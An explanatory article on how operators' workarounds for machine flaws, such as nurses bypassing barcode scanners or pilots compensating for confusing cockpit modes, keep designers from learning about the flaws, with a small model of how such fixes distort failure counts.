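# How operator workarounds hide machine flaws from the people who design them

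## What a workaround is, and how a flaw normally reaches the designer

A workaround is a way to get a task done despite a flaw in the machine, without fixing the flaw. Nurses, pilots and office clerks rely on workarounds, and some of their work would stop without them. But designers learn about flaws largely from the trouble they cause, and a good workaround removes that trouble. A designer may therefore hear least about a flaw when users have become best at coping with it. The problem has a long history in weapons, aircraft and medical equipment. It also arises with AI assistants and agents, because a user who gets a bad answer can often reword the question, get a better one and move on.

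### The terms

Suppose a bakery buys an oven whose back right corner runs too hot, and the loaves in that corner burn on the first morning. Within a week, the baker has learned to turn every tray halfway through the bake, and the bread browns evenly. A year later, she turns the trays and puts the wettest dough in the hot corner out of habit, and she has never called the manufacturer.

The baker is the operator, the person who uses the machine in real work. The designer is whoever has the authority and the means to change the machine, which here is the oven's manufacturer and in other cases is a navy bureau or an AI developer. Turning the trays is a workaround. Compensation is broader and covers everything the operator does to make up for the flaw, including the baker's habits with wet dough as well as the deliberate turning. Field data is everything the designer learns from real use, which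 for this oven is one sale and no complaints. In general it includes service calls, returns, complaints, and any logs or usage statistics the machine records.

Here, "operator" has its older meaning of the person at the controls, which for an AI assistant is the person typing the question. AI companies use the word for a business that builds a product on their model, here called a deploying company.

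Scholars of information systems give "workaround" a broader sense. Alter (2014), in *Theory of Workarounds*, applies it to any goal-driven change in how people work that gets them past an obstacle, which may be a management rule or a defect. In one of Alter's examples, hotel staff quietly used the guests' faster network because the company's own network limited email attachments to a few megabytes. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, reviewed 84 papers and found that researchers had used the word for different phenomena, which put some of the field's conclusions in doubt. The most common explanation for workarounds in those papers was a misfit between system and work, in which the system either lacks something its users need or forces something on them that gets in their way.

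To study what designers hear about, it helps to define a workaround more narrowly, as something an operator does about a machine's flaw that leaves the flaw in place. This is close to an IBM definition, reprinted by Alter, which describes an action that eases a computing problem without solving it. "Flaw" here includes both parts that break and designs that suit the work badly, because a designer could fix either.

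Alter also lists the conditions a workaround requires, and two of them affect who ends up hiding a flaw. A person must notice an obstacle and be able to think of a way past it and carry it out. A novice baker may meet neither condition, and so burns the bread and complains. An expert could describe the fault far more precisely, but works around it and so has no burnt bread to complain about.

### From the flaw to the redesign

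In the ordinary course of things, news of a flaw reaches the designer in steps:

1. A flaw appears in the machine.
2. An operator meets it.
3. The task succeeds or fails.
4. Someone reports the flaw, or nobody does.
5. Someone counts the reports.
6. The designer reads the count.
7. The designer changes the machine or leaves it alone.

If the baker had never thought of turning the trays, she would have kept burning bread and eventually called for a repair. If forty other bakeries had also complained about the same corner, somebody at the manufacturer would have seen the complaints, and the engineers would have had a reason to move the heating element.

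A workaround hides a flaw mainly by changing the outcome of the task. Loaves that would have burnt come out well, so nothing reaches the manufacturer through any channel that depends on failure, such as returns or accident reports. An operator whose bread is fine also gains little from calling to report the flaw. The manufacturer therefore counts too few failures, and an engineer who reads the low count may conclude that the oven is sound. Even an engineer who knows about the hot corner may leave it alone because bakers evidently manage.

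Avoidance can break the chain even earlier. If the baker stops using the back right corner, she no longer encounters the flaw, and the manufacturer could observe at most slightly smaller batches. The operator can influence every link in the chain except whether the flaw exists.

*Workarounds* (Deutsch, 2017) describes two incidents at Pennsylvania hospitals, taken from the state's patient safety reporting system. In one, a nurse could not scan a medicine because its barcode was incomplete. The pharmacy told the nurse to type in the patient's name and record number and to document the check by hand. This helped the patient, but nobody examined the cause of the bad label. In the other, the scanner rejected a barcode, and the pharmacy found that the medicine was not on the hospital's standard list. It approved an override but also asked for a report to the hospital's incident system so that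 someone could look into the cause. The manual entry was a first-order fix, which only clears the obstacle, while the override with a report was a second-order fix, which also tells someone about the cause or acts on it. Both incidents reached the state's system, but that system cannot include barcode problems that nurses dealt with and never mentioned.

In one aviation case, operators kept compensating for a flaw even though reports of it existed. In 1992 an airliner crashed near Strasbourg after its crew apparently confused two settings of the automatic flight controls. The crew entered 33, meaning a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the automation was in a different mode, in which 33 meant a descent at 3,300 feet per minute. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) drew on remarks made after the crash by Captain C. Seaman, then head of safety at British Airways.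 British Airways had had an incident involving the same confusion early in its use of the Airbus A320, which ended safely when a ground-proximity warning sounded and the pilots broke off the approach. Another airline had two similar incidents on record.

Seaman then learned that British Airways' own training captains had put together informal lessons to prevent exactly this mistake. Yet the A320 pilots Seaman met were very reluctant to admit that the cockpit design might be flawed. Seaman concluded that the industry was relying on pilots to adapt to a weakness in the design, which remained in place and could trap a later crew. Incident-reporting systems had picked up several of these events, so the flaw was never completely hidden. But the lessons could make further incidents rarer without making the two modes any harder to confuse. Woods and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how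 people read such reports. Someone who sees only a mix-up between two particular modes can miss the wider problem, which is that crews lose track of what the automation is doing.

### Four situations that look alike from the factory

If a manufacturer receives no complaints about an oven, it still cannot tell what is happening in the kitchen. In the central case of a hidden workaround, the machine has a flaw, the operator compensates for it, and the designer does not know. The bakery as first described is an example.

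Suppose instead that the manufacturer has found the hot corner and sent every customer a card telling them to turn the trays until a new fan arrives. The baker does the same thing as before, but she is now applying an interim fix that the designer approves. This fits a definition in Alter's collection, from a 2007 work by Taylor, Cannon and Wheeldon, in which a workaround reduces the impact of a problem "for which a full resolution is not yet available". The designer already knows about the flaw, and whether the new fan ever arrives depends on the designer's priorities.

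Misuse differs from a workaround because the operator is not making up for a flaw. A baker who dries wet aprons in an oven is misusing it, and if the aprons catch fire, the designer learns little about how well the oven bakes. Alter counts as workarounds some behaviour that this narrower scheme treats as misuse. In five nursing homes, the software for ordering medicines blocked excessive doses, as its designers intended. Staff got around the block by entering the same medicine several times until the entries added up to the full dose, although they could have discussed the dose with a pharmacist or physician. Misuse can also spoil field data directly. Alter imagines a field technician who logs their own mistake as "customer error", which Alter calls plain lying.

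Workarounds are not always easy to distinguish from misuse. In a third incident from Deutsch, a nurse was about to give a high-risk medicine to a patient in isolation and found that part of the barcode was missing. The nurse gave the medicine, then went back to the store and scanned an undamaged label to complete the record. The scan showed that it was the wrong medicine for the patient. The nurse's action was a workaround because the damaged label was a real flaw, but it also bypassed a safety check that would have caught the error. Calling an action a workaround does not imply that it was safe, admirable or reckless. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk suggest that where the technology is bad, workarounds may have prevented more medical errors than they caused.

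The remaining possibility is that nobody has noticed the flaw. Suppose the oven's thermometer reads a few degrees low, the bread comes out a little dry, and the baker blames the flour. She isn't working around the fault, because she doesn't know about it, so the manufacturer doesn't hear about it, just as it doesn't hear about the hot corner. A visitor who spends a morning in the bakery will see the baker turn the trays and can ask her why, but asking won't reveal the thermometer's error. Somebody has to test the thermometer to find it.

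Habit blurs this boundary too. After some years the baker may see turning the trays as part of baking and not think to mention it, even when asked about faults. Deutsch notes that some workarounds become so embedded in the routine of care that they are hard to detect.

### Where the idea comes from

The study of workarounds in computing begins with Les Gasser, whose 1986 paper "The integration of computing and routine work" came from his doctoral research at the University of Southern California in the early 1980s. *A chronology of definitions*, a history of the term, sets out his argument. Gasser used the word "slip" for a shortfall in the time, money, attention or technology that a worker needs for a task. Working around was one of three strategies people used to accommodate slip in computing. It meant deliberately using a computer system in ways it was not designed for, or avoiding the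 system and doing the work by other means.

Gasser also stressed that each person's task depends on the work of many others. This helps explain why people improvise instead of stopping, since a clerk who waits for a repair delays everyone further along. The paper's conclusion touches on how flaws reach the designer: users had difficulty getting problems fixed when the demands of their own work conflicted with the demands on the people involved in the repair.

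Ten years later, the physician Richard Cook and the engineer David Woods described compensation in detail. In *Adapting to new technology in the operating room* (1996), they report how physicians used a new, highly integrated computer system during 22 anaesthesia procedures for heart and chest surgery. The system created extra work, which tended to fall at the busiest moments, a pattern they call clumsy automation. The physicians responded both by adapting the device so that they could keep working as they always had (system tailoring) and by changing their own way of working to suit the device (task tailoring).

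The earlier book by Woods and colleagues, including Cook, argues that practitioners "insulate the larger system from device deficiencies", and gives examples from the same line of research. Physicians set up the new device beforehand so that they would hardly need to touch it at critical times, although this cancelled many of its supposed advantages. A sample of its use in heart surgery over the first three months showed that physicians used only a limited part of its many menu options. Their task tailoring included learning when to clear accumulated windows from the screen, so that important readings would not be buried during a crisis.

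One of the two forms of tailoring is probably easier for a designer to find. A designer could see an unusual device setup by visiting the hospital and could find neglected menus in usage logs, though a menu might equally be neglected because nobody needed it. But a physician's private routine for clearing the screen leaves the machine looking as if it works as intended. *Behind Human Error* treats the limits of such coping as a latent failure, a weakness that shows only when other things go wrong at the same time.

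Safety research offers a more general explanation of why designers miss these adaptations. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, distinguishes work as imagined, or how people assume work should be done, from work as done, or what actually happens. Hollnagel traces the distinction to French ergonomics of the 1950s. Anyone who designs a tool has to imagine its use, so a gap between the two is unavoidable. The baker who plans her own morning can close the gap within hours, because she sees that the plan was wrong and changes it. The oven's engineers, however, imagine work that other people will do later and elsewhere, and Hollnagel argues that people in that position get few chances for feedback or learning. Their information tends to be incomplete, late and partly out of date. Field data are also a stand-in for the work itself. Shorrock (2020), in *Proxies for work-as-done*,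 argues that attempts to understand or change work almost always start from such a stand-in.

Hollnagel and Clay-Williams use the two terms to compare what people expect with what people do, without favouring either, and Hollnagel would have managers treat the difference as a source of information. *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance*, an earlier paper by the operating-room researchers on the heart-surgery computer, proposes a similar use for tailoring. It suggests studying users' adaptations to expose hidden patterns in how they handle data, which could help designers build better systems. Somebody has to look for this information, but Hollnagel regrets that organisations feel obliged to explain how work was done when it has gone wrong and hardly ever do so when it has gone well. If a task succeeds through a workaround, nobody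 at the manufacturer has a reason to investigate unless the operator raises the matter.

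## Why operators fix the problem in front of them and do not report it

Most of the direct evidence on whether operators report problems comes from hospitals. Nurses run into missing supplies, broken equipment and unclear instructions all day and can usually get past them alone, and an observer can follow them to see what they do next. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) describes 239 hours spent observing 26 nurses in nine hospitals, along with interviews with 12 nurses.

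### What nurses did about 194 failures

Tucker and Edmondson recorded 194 failures and divided them into 166 problems and 28 errors. A problem occurs when something a nurse needs is missing, late or wrong, or when something gets in the way of her work. An error is a task that someone does wrongly or unnecessarily even though the information to prevent it already exists. For example, staff prepared a patient for a colonoscopy before the specialist had reviewed her case and cancelled the procedure. Problems are the better test of whether operators report what they know, because a nurse knows about a problem at once, while nobody notices an error while making it.

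For 93% of the problems, the nurse made a first-order fix and took no further action. One night nurse who ran out of clean linen took some from another unit, including several extra sets for her colleagues. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit had less linen, and the people who supplied her own unit had no reason to change anything.

Only 7% of the responses included any second-order action, even though the researchers counted anything that called attention to the problem. In one example, a new intensive-care nurse moved a sleeping two-year-old to another ward and left him on a specialised bed that her unit needed back. The receiving nurse dealt with the bed, then phoned the intensive-care unit's manager so that the manager could explain the rule to the new nurse. The caller began with "I don't want to get anyone in trouble". Nurses who needed help usually avoided such calls. For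 42% of the problems, they turned to someone they were socially close to, who was often not the person best placed to correct the cause.

Nurses spent an average of 33 minutes of each eight-hour shift coping with failures. Tucker and Edmondson estimate that this lost time costs a 200-bed hospital $256,000 a year, though they assume nurses lose 8% of the shift, and 33 minutes is closer to 7%.

Few of these failures were flaws in a machine. In 91% of the problems, information or materials had failed to reach the nurse properly, often from another department such as central supply. That department is in the designer's position, since it could remove the cause but mostly did not hear about the problem. Harvard Gazette (2002) reported an example from the same research that is closer to a faulty device: security tags kept falling off newborns' ankles, and each time the nurses searched the nursery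 for them.

Seven per cent of 166 problems is about twelve cases, too few to give a reporting rate for hospitals in general. A standard calculation that treats the problems as independent puts the underlying rate between 4% and 12%, but the uncertainty is wider than that because all the problems involved only 26 nurses. One small community hospital supplied 34% of the hours, and another supplied 90 minutes.

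But Tucker and Edmondson chose the other eight hospitals for their reputations for excellent nursing, and they found much the same pattern at every site. This makes it hard to blame the lack of reporting on poor staff. Nine out of ten nurses they watched for a whole shift stayed afterwards without pay, for an average of 45 minutes, to finish their patients' care.

### A balance that depends on tired people

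Tucker and Edmondson explain the pattern with a causal loop diagram, which uses arrows to show how some things raise or lower others. An obstacle prompts a first-order fix, which removes the obstacle. System dynamics specialists call this a balancing loop. A thermostat works the same way. When the temperature falls, it switches on the heating, which brings the temperature back up.

Fixing the problem also makes a nurse less likely to report it. The fix uses up minutes that the nurse could have spent finding the cause or telling someone about it. Seven of nine nurses told the interviewers that they felt gratified when they found a way round an obstacle, and a nurse who enjoys coping alone has less reason to involve anyone else. Managers strengthen the habit. Seventy per cent of the nurses interviewed believed their manager expected them to work through daily disruptions by themselves, and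 one predicted that a manager who heard about a small problem would answer, "Solve it yourself."

Exhaustion comes later, and the diagram marks this delay with two slashes across the arrow. Nurses who spend months patching the same kinds of problems grow tired and frustrated and put even less effort into addressing the causes, and some leave.

On any one day, nurses clear obstacles as they appear, so the ward seems to be coping. Tucker and Edmondson call this balance illusory because the fixes do not slow the arrival of new obstacles, and the ward copes only while the nurses can keep up the effort. They advise managers who hear of no failures to suspect that they are too absent or unreceptive for staff to tell them. Researchers later acted on this suspicion in a trial of managers' visits to wards.

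The evidence is stronger for some parts of the loop than for others. The observers saw nurses fix problems without reporting them. The evidence for the effects of pride and managers' attitudes comes from a dozen interviews, and nobody followed the nurses long enough to measure whether exhaustion reduced their reporting.

### Barcode scanners and the spare wristband

In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied a case where the machine was often the obstacle. Before giving a medicine, a nurse scans the barcodes on the package and the patient's wristband. The computer compares both with the doctor's order and warns the nurse if the patient, drug, dose, route or time is wrong.

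Between 2003 and 2006, the researchers watched and shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, attended meetings about the system, took part in one hospital's formal analysis of how the process could fail, and examined a month of computer logs from four hospitals. They argue that any one method alone would have revealed only some of the workarounds.

The researchers found 15 types of workaround. Seven omit a step, such as scanning the patient's wristband. One puts steps out of order, as when a nurse records a dose before the patient has swallowed it. The other seven involve steps that the hospital had not authorised. For example, nurses stuck spare copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, carts and clipboards, or wore them on their sleeves, and scanned those instead of the wristbands.

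Koppel and colleagues traced these practices to 31 probable causes, which they grouped under technology, tasks, organisation, patients and surroundings. The causes included dead batteries, carts that did not fit through doors, and wristbands that patients had chewed. Some medicine labels were unreadable because someone had covered the barcode with a sticker reminding staff to scan it. The researchers judged none of the workarounds malicious.

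The logs recorded an override whenever a nurse documented a medicine without a confirming scan. In December 2005, nurses at the four hospitals overrode the system for 10.3% of medicines (31,772 of 307,698) and 4.2% of the times it should have confirmed the patient's identity (6,035 of 142,203). Koppel and colleagues warn that these figures do not measure how common workarounds were. A nurse who scans a spare wristband on a doorjamb does not trigger an override, so the log shows what looks like a correct bedside scan.

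Even the recorded overrides were often uninformative. The system required a reason for each one, but for 24,620 of the medicine overrides (77%), the only reason given was that the barcode would not scan. An engineer reading those entries could tell that something was badly wrong, but not whether to repair the label, the scanner or the software.

Reporting a flaw is often necessary to get it fixed, but Koppel and colleagues also found that it is sometimes not enough. They describe the causes of workarounds as "hiding in plain sight" because staff often reported them, hospital committees routinely discussed them, and vendors knew about many of them. One group of hospitals replaced the batteries in all its machines, and vendors changed hardware and software in response to some of the researchers' findings. Other known flaws remained, which the researchers attributed partly to faith in the technology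 and to the many separate units that shared responsibility for the system.

### What a report costs the person who makes it

Hewitt and Chreim (2015), in *Fix and forget or fix and report*, asked 40 staff at a teaching hospital in Ontario what they did about safety problems they could solve themselves. Most said they fixed the problem and forgot it. A nurse educator recalled a batch of alcohol swabs that had dried out. Nurses would open five or six to find a wet one and carry on, until somebody finally asked why the swabs were dry.

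Staff saw no need to report a mistake that had not harmed the patient. One nurse had heard that picking up the wrong bag of fluid and putting it back counted as a reportable near miss, and objected that "we would drown in paperwork". Both rare and common problems went unreported, because staff tended to treat a problem with one patient as a one-off and to put up with frequent problems as part of working in a big hospital.

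The risk of blame also discourages reporting. *I know I shouldn't but …* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025) reports on 91 shifts of observation in six wards of two Australian hospitals, with 113 participants. The study's ethics approvals appear to date from 2009 and 2010, so the fieldwork is probably much older than the paper. Nurses lowered their voices when they discussed workarounds with the electronic medicines system and called them "dodgy" or "naughty". They believed that managers tacitly relied on rule-breaking but would not defend a nurse if something went wrong. In a private interview, one nurse denied ever using workarounds, although the observer had seen the nurse use them.

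The software could increase nurses' fear of blame. At one hospital, an alert for overdue medicine appeared beside the patient's name on the ward's list, and staff could easily work out which nurse was responsible. Nurses there took the alert as a sign of personal failure. At the other hospital, the alert appeared only inside the patient's record, and nurses generally treated it as a reminder. Nurses at the second hospital also shared patients as a team, which may explain some of the difference. Debono and colleagues saw nurses mark late medicines as "delayed" in the record, which made the alert disappear.

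A simple inequality brings these pressures together. An operator who considers only their own interests will report a flaw when

*p* × *b* > *t* + *k*

Here *p* is the chance that the report leads to a repair, *b* is the value of the repair to the operator, *t* is the time the report takes, and *k* is the expected blame (the chance of being blamed multiplied by how bad that would be). The same terms apply to a chatbot user deciding whether to send feedback on a bad answer.

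Suppose a scanner cannot read one brand of label, and a nurse spends two minutes a shift typing in the details. She expects to work 100 more shifts on the ward, so a repair would save her 200 minutes. A report takes 15 minutes. She also sees a one-in-ten chance of a reprimand, which she would give up 50 minutes to avoid, so the risk is equivalent to another 5 minutes. With a total of 20 minutes against a possible saving of 200, reporting is worthwhile for her only if the chance of a repair is above 20/200, or 10%.

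At first she guesses that one report in four leads to a repair, so her expected gain is 50 minutes and she files a report. Nothing happens, and nothing happens when she reports other flaws of about the same size. If she gives her initial guess the weight of four past reports, one of them successful, then after *n* unanswered reports her estimate falls to 1/(4 + *n*). After six, her estimate is 10%, the expected gain no longer exceeds the time a report takes, and she stops reporting flaws.

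From then on she gets no new evidence about whether anyone answers reports. A more responsive manager could arrive the next week, and she would not find out without filing one. If she tells new colleagues not to bother, they may never file a report either. A nurse whom Tucker and Edmondson interviewed described this outcome on her own floor, where nurses used to suggest changes: "No one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying."

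Recent studies contain similar complaints. In *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* (2025), 52 people who had filed incident reports named shortcomings in how their organisations processed them. Nineteen said that reports rarely led to concrete changes, 12 said that they got no feedback, and 7 mentioned blame or fear of the consequences. Because all 52 had filed reports, these counts are weak evidence about people who never report. Healthcare staff interviewed for *A Qualitative Exploration of the Perspectives on Medication Error Among Healthcare Professionals* (2026) also described reports that led to nothing, and silence about mistakes that someone had caught in time.

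The inequality also implies that skill alone can stop a report. If practice cuts the nurse's typing from two minutes to 30 seconds, a repair would save her only 50 minutes over 100 shifts. Even at her original, hopeful estimate of a one in four chance of a repair, she can expect to save 12.5 minutes, less than the 20 she stands to lose by reporting, so she never files a first report. Yet if 30 nurses on the ward each lose two minutes a shift, the repair would save them 6,000 minutes over that period. With a 5% chance of a repair, her 15-minute report would save the ward an expected 300 minutes, only 10 of them hers.

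Tucker's *The Impact of Workaround Difficulty on Frontline Employees' Response to Operational Failures* (2016) supports the link between easy workarounds and silence. In one experiment, nurses prepared medicines without knowing that two supplies were missing. Tucker randomly placed half of them near a pharmacy that stocked the missing items and the other half far away. Nurses in the far group were more likely to offer an idea for improvement, as the inequality predicts, because the failure caused them more trouble. But they were also less likely to stick to workarounds that hospital policy allowed, because risky substitutes were nearby. Making a workaround harder can therefore produce more information but put patients at greater risk. In a second experiment, nurses in the far group followed policy more often when they had good access to the person in charge of the process.

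Few nurses make this calculation, and Hewitt and Chreim point out that people who stay silent out of habit have not always decided to. The inequality also leaves out duty and concern for colleagues, which add to the left-hand side and help explain why some people keep reporting when it is not in their own interest.

### When the workaround is good care

Many people who work in hospitals object to criticism of workarounds. In answers to a seminar audience, published by ISRN, a research network for improving healthcare, Tucker said that listeners usually complain that she makes workarounds sound bad when they could be helping the patient.

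People who defend workarounds have good examples. Debono and colleagues observed nurses who were required by hospital policy to wheel the computer to every bedside. Because the computer could carry infection from one room to the next, nurses often left it at the door of an infectious patient's room. Some then had a colleague stand in the doorway and read the record aloud while they prepared the medicine, which restored part of the check they had given up. Following other rules would have taken more staff time than the wards had. One nurse said that if two nurses went to the bedside for every intravenous medicine, as policy required, patients would die waiting for their drugs.

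Many nurses saw such improvisation as a sign of expertise. According to the Harvard Gazette's *When problem-solving is a problem*, the most experienced nurses in Tucker's research were especially good at solving minor problems and getting back to their patients.

Evidence on how workarounds affect patients is mixed. Tucker, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *When do workarounds help or hurt patient outcomes?*, surveyed more than 4,000 nurses and matched their answers to nearly 22,000 patient assessments on 262 hospital units. They looked at pressure injuries, the sores that form when a patient lies too long in one position. Overall, units with more workarounds did not have significantly more of these injuries.

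The link between workarounds and injuries depended on how often supplies, equipment and internal services failed. On units where such failures were rare, an increase of one standard deviation in workarounds was associated with about a 50% higher risk of injury. On units where failures were common, more workarounds were associated with slightly fewer injuries, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. This fits the view that workarounds are most defensible where something is broken. However, it is a correlation for a single kind of harm, and units with frequent failures may also differ in other ways.

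Skilled staff can also misjudge a shortcut. Tucker and colleagues report that in the earlier experiment, some nurses lacked the right insulin syringe and calculated how to convert the dose for a different one. Eight of the 137 participants miscalculated and gave the simulated patient ten times the prescribed dose.

Even if the defenders are right about every case, a fix can be the best thing for the patient and still deprive the designer of information. A nurse may be right each time she leaves the computer outside an isolation room, but the people who could build one that is easy to disinfect still need to know that she does it. Some good workarounds also give designers false information. Debono and colleagues found nurses who gave medicines early and signed for them at the scheduled time, so the record showed a punctual medicine round that had never taken place. A member of the software's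 support team admitted having to infer from the system's data what the nurses had done.

Deutsch notes that a workaround may be better than the official procedure, but other staff cannot adopt it if nobody discusses it. A nurse can also protect the patient and still report the problem, because Pennsylvania's reporting system has categories for unsafe conditions and for events that someone stopped before they reached a patient.

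The defence of workarounds is a strong argument against punishing them. Operators who expected more blame would report less, and the flaw that prompted the workaround would remain. Tucker and Edmondson would instead change what managers admire. Their model employee is a "noisy complainer", who finds the missing linen and then tells both the manager and the supply department about the shortage.

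## How unreported fixes distort failure counts

A ward full of Tucker and Edmondson's "noisy complainers" would appear to have worse equipment than a ward where nurses work around problems without reporting them. The manufacturer can rarely watch either group at work. It receives a count of failures and perhaps a count of uses, divides failures by uses, and compares the result with last year's rate or a competitor's. The error in that rate depends on how often operators compensate for flaws and how often anyone reports it.

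### Two machines and their records

A small model with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose a flaw appears in a share *p* of all uses (*p* no longer means the chance of a repair, as it did in the inequality about reporting). Operators compensate in a share *c* of those cases, and the task succeeds. In the other cases it fails. Somebody records an uncompensated case with probability *q* and a compensated case with probability *r*. The recorded failure rate is then

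*p* × [(1 − *c*) × *q* + *c* × *r*]

The first part of the bracket covers the failures, and the second covers tasks that a workaround rescued.

Machine A's flaw appears in 2% of uses, but operators know a good trick for it and compensate 95% of the time. Machine B's flaw appears in only 0.5% of uses, and operators manage to compensate for half of those cases. On both machines, *q* is 80% and *r* is 3%. Over 10,000 uses, the model gives these figures:

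| | Times the flaw appears | Share compensated | Records of failures | Records of rescued tasks | All records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 200 | 95% | 8.0 | 5.7 | 13.7 |
| Machine B | 50 | 50% | 20.0 | 0.8 | 20.8 |
| Machine A, after more practice | 200 | 99% | 1.6 | 5.9 | 7.5 |

Machine A has four times as many faults as machine B but a third fewer failure records, so a hospital that chose between them based on those records would buy the worse machine.

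The ranking is wrong because about 42% of machine B's faults enter the record and only 7% of machine A's do. At these rates, machine A could have almost six times as many faults as machine B and still have fewer on record. A fair comparison would require the operators of both machines to compensate and report to the same degree, which is unlikely if one flaw is much easier to work around than the other.

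The last row of the table shows a false improvement. Machine A's records fell by 45% because its operators became more skilled, while the machine itself stayed the same. If its engineers had released a modification that year, they could easily have credited it with the fall. A modification that really halved the flaw, with operators still compensating 95% of the time, would have produced 6.9 records, which nobody could distinguish from 7.5 in practice. If experienced staff leave and their replacements compensate only 80% of the time, the records rise to about 37, and the unchanged machine seems to have deteriorated.

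A similar effect may explain a result from Switzerland. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, Schwappach, Hautz and colleagues (2026) surveyed physicians about their patient-record software and found that those with less than a year's experience of their current system were more likely to describe a recent safety incident. The researchers could not tell whether newcomers had more incidents or were more willing to mention them, though they thought willingness was unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the model, newcomers would have more failures even on an identical machine, because they have not yet learned to compensate.

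Compensation also affects which flaws the designer hears about. Suppose a machine has a confusing menu that causes trouble in 100 of every 10,000 uses, and operators cope with it 98% of the time. The machine also freezes in 10 of every 10,000 uses, which operators can't work around. With the same *q* and *r*, the menu produces 4.5 records and the freezes produce 8, so freezes make up 64% of the records although they are only 9% of the trouble.

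An engineer may be right to fix the freezes first, since they stop the work every time. But the record doesn't show how much effort the menu takes, or what will happen when a tired or new operator uses it. Similarly, physicians in the Swiss survey had formally reported 70.5% of incidents involving crashes, outages and slow performance, but only 29.7% of those involving confusing layouts and other usability problems. The survey had no question about workarounds, so they are only one possible reason for the difference.

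### Why a longer record does not help

An engineer cannot use the formula to work backwards from the count to *p*, because the recorded rate depends on four unknown numbers.

Even if *q* and *r* were known exactly, the flaw's true frequency could lie anywhere in a wide range. Machine A's 13.7 records per 10,000 uses are consistent with a flaw that appears 17 times if operators never compensate, or 457 times if they always do. The highest possible value is about 27 times the lowest, a ratio equal to *q* divided by *r*.

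Collecting more of the same data would not narrow this range. After a million uses, the engineer would know the recorded failure rate precisely but still not know how many faults occurred for each recorded failure. To find that out, somebody has to measure how often operators compensate, for example by watching a sample of them, or make the machine log the flaw whether or not the task fails.

In the last row of the table, where operators compensate 99% of the time, nearly four fifths of the records come from workarounds that operators reported, so the count can depend heavily on a few conscientious people. If a new manager persuaded staff to report 10% of their workarounds instead of 3%, the records would rise from 7.5 to about 21, and the machine would look almost three times as bad. For an AI assistant, *r*, the share of workarounds reported, may be even lower, since a user who rewords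 a question often leaves no sign that the first answer was wrong.

### Estimating the missing cases from two lists

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many cases nobody recorded if they have two separate lists. The method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals. They catch, mark and release some fish, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose a hospital has two lists of the same pump fault over one year. Nurses filed incident reports on 40 faults, repair technicians logged 30, and 12 faults appear on both lists. The technicians therefore caught 12 of the nurses' 40, or 30%. If they caught 30% of all the faults, then their 30 entries imply a total of 100:

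total = first count × second count ÷ overlap = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The lists contain 58 different faults between them, so an estimated 42 escaped both.

This reasoning assumes that every fault had the same chance of getting onto a given list, and that being on one list did not affect its chance of being on the other. Workarounds break the first assumption, because a nurse who gets the pump going again herself has little reason to file a report and no reason to call a technician.

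If the hospital really had 300 faults, the 100 above and another 200 that nurses dealt with and never mentioned, neither list would change and the estimate would still be 100. That is a correct estimate of the number of faults that could reach the lists, but the engineer may take it for the total number of faults. Even if each list independently picked up 2% of the other 200 faults, the nurses would have 44 entries, the technicians 34, and the overlap would still be about 12, so the estimate would rise only to about 124.

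The estimate from two lists can also be too high. This would happen if the hospital told nurses they didn't need to report a fault once they had called a technician, because few faults would then appear on both lists. The method works best when the second list comes from someone, such as an observer on the ward, whose chance of noticing a fault doesn't depend on whether the task failed.

### What studies have measured

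In the mid-1980s, the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, traced how far reports of faulty medical devices travelled beyond the hospital. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986) covers ten kinds of device, including infusion pumps, replacement heart valves and anaesthesia machines. A panel of experts chose kinds that were likely to cause problems, so that there would be reports to trace.

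*Medical Devices* (Chelimsky, 1987), testimony to Congress by the director of the GAO division responsible for the study, describes how researchers traced reports of device problems. Staff at a nationally representative sample of community hospitals described the most significant problem they had had in 1984 with one of the devices and named any outside organisation they had told. The researchers asked that organisation whether it had received the report and passed it on, and repeated this until the trail stopped or reached the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States.

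The survey results, scaled up to all such hospitals, implied 1,175 problems, with a margin of error of 115. Hospitals had reported 593 of them, about half, to an outside organisation. The manufacturers' central files contained 12% of the incidents, and the FDA's files contained less than 1%. Some reports never reached the central files. More than half of the reports to manufacturers went only to a regional office, which may not have forwarded them, and hospitals had made 83% of their reports by word of mouth.

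According to GAO, hospitals took steps to prevent 85% of the problems from recurring, most often by repairing or replacing a defective part. Unlike fetching linen from another ward, such a repair deals with the cause, but only in that hospital. Other hospitals with the same device learned nothing from it, and the FDA, which could have acted for all of them, had almost no information to act on.

Staff were less likely to report a problem to anyone outside the hospital if it had injured a patient, and one of the unreported problems involved a patient's death. This is a difficulty for the model because the distortions described above depend on *q* being larger than *r*. If the two were equal, the recorded rate would be *p* × *q* whatever the operators did. That rate would be too low but would still rank machines correctly, as long as *q* was the same for all of them. An injury is not the same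 as an uncompensated fault, since a pump that stops may hurt nobody if a spare is nearby. Still, the 80% in the model is an assumption, and fear of blame or a lawsuit could push the real figure far below it.

GAO's figures probably understate the total loss, because each respondent described one problem that seemed significant. A fault that a nurse worked around in ten seconds would seldom seem significant.

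The survey covered the year before a federal rule requiring manufacturers to report serious problems took full effect. A 1990 law strengthened reporting further. GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) found that manufacturers sent the FDA almost four times as many reports in fiscal years 1991 to 1994 as in the four years before. Anyone who read those counts as a measure of quality would have concluded that American medical devices had become much more dangerous. GAO also found that the FDA did not systematically act on the extra reports, so the early warning Congress wanted still did not exist.

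More recent studies still find that a large share of problems goes unreported, though each measures something slightly different. In the Swiss survey of December 2024, 398 physicians described an incident from the previous four weeks that they thought had put patient safety at risk. Half of these incidents had not been reported to an incident-reporting system, the IT department or the vendor, and 17.6% of the physicians had told nobody. Fewer than one in ten invited physicians completed the survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

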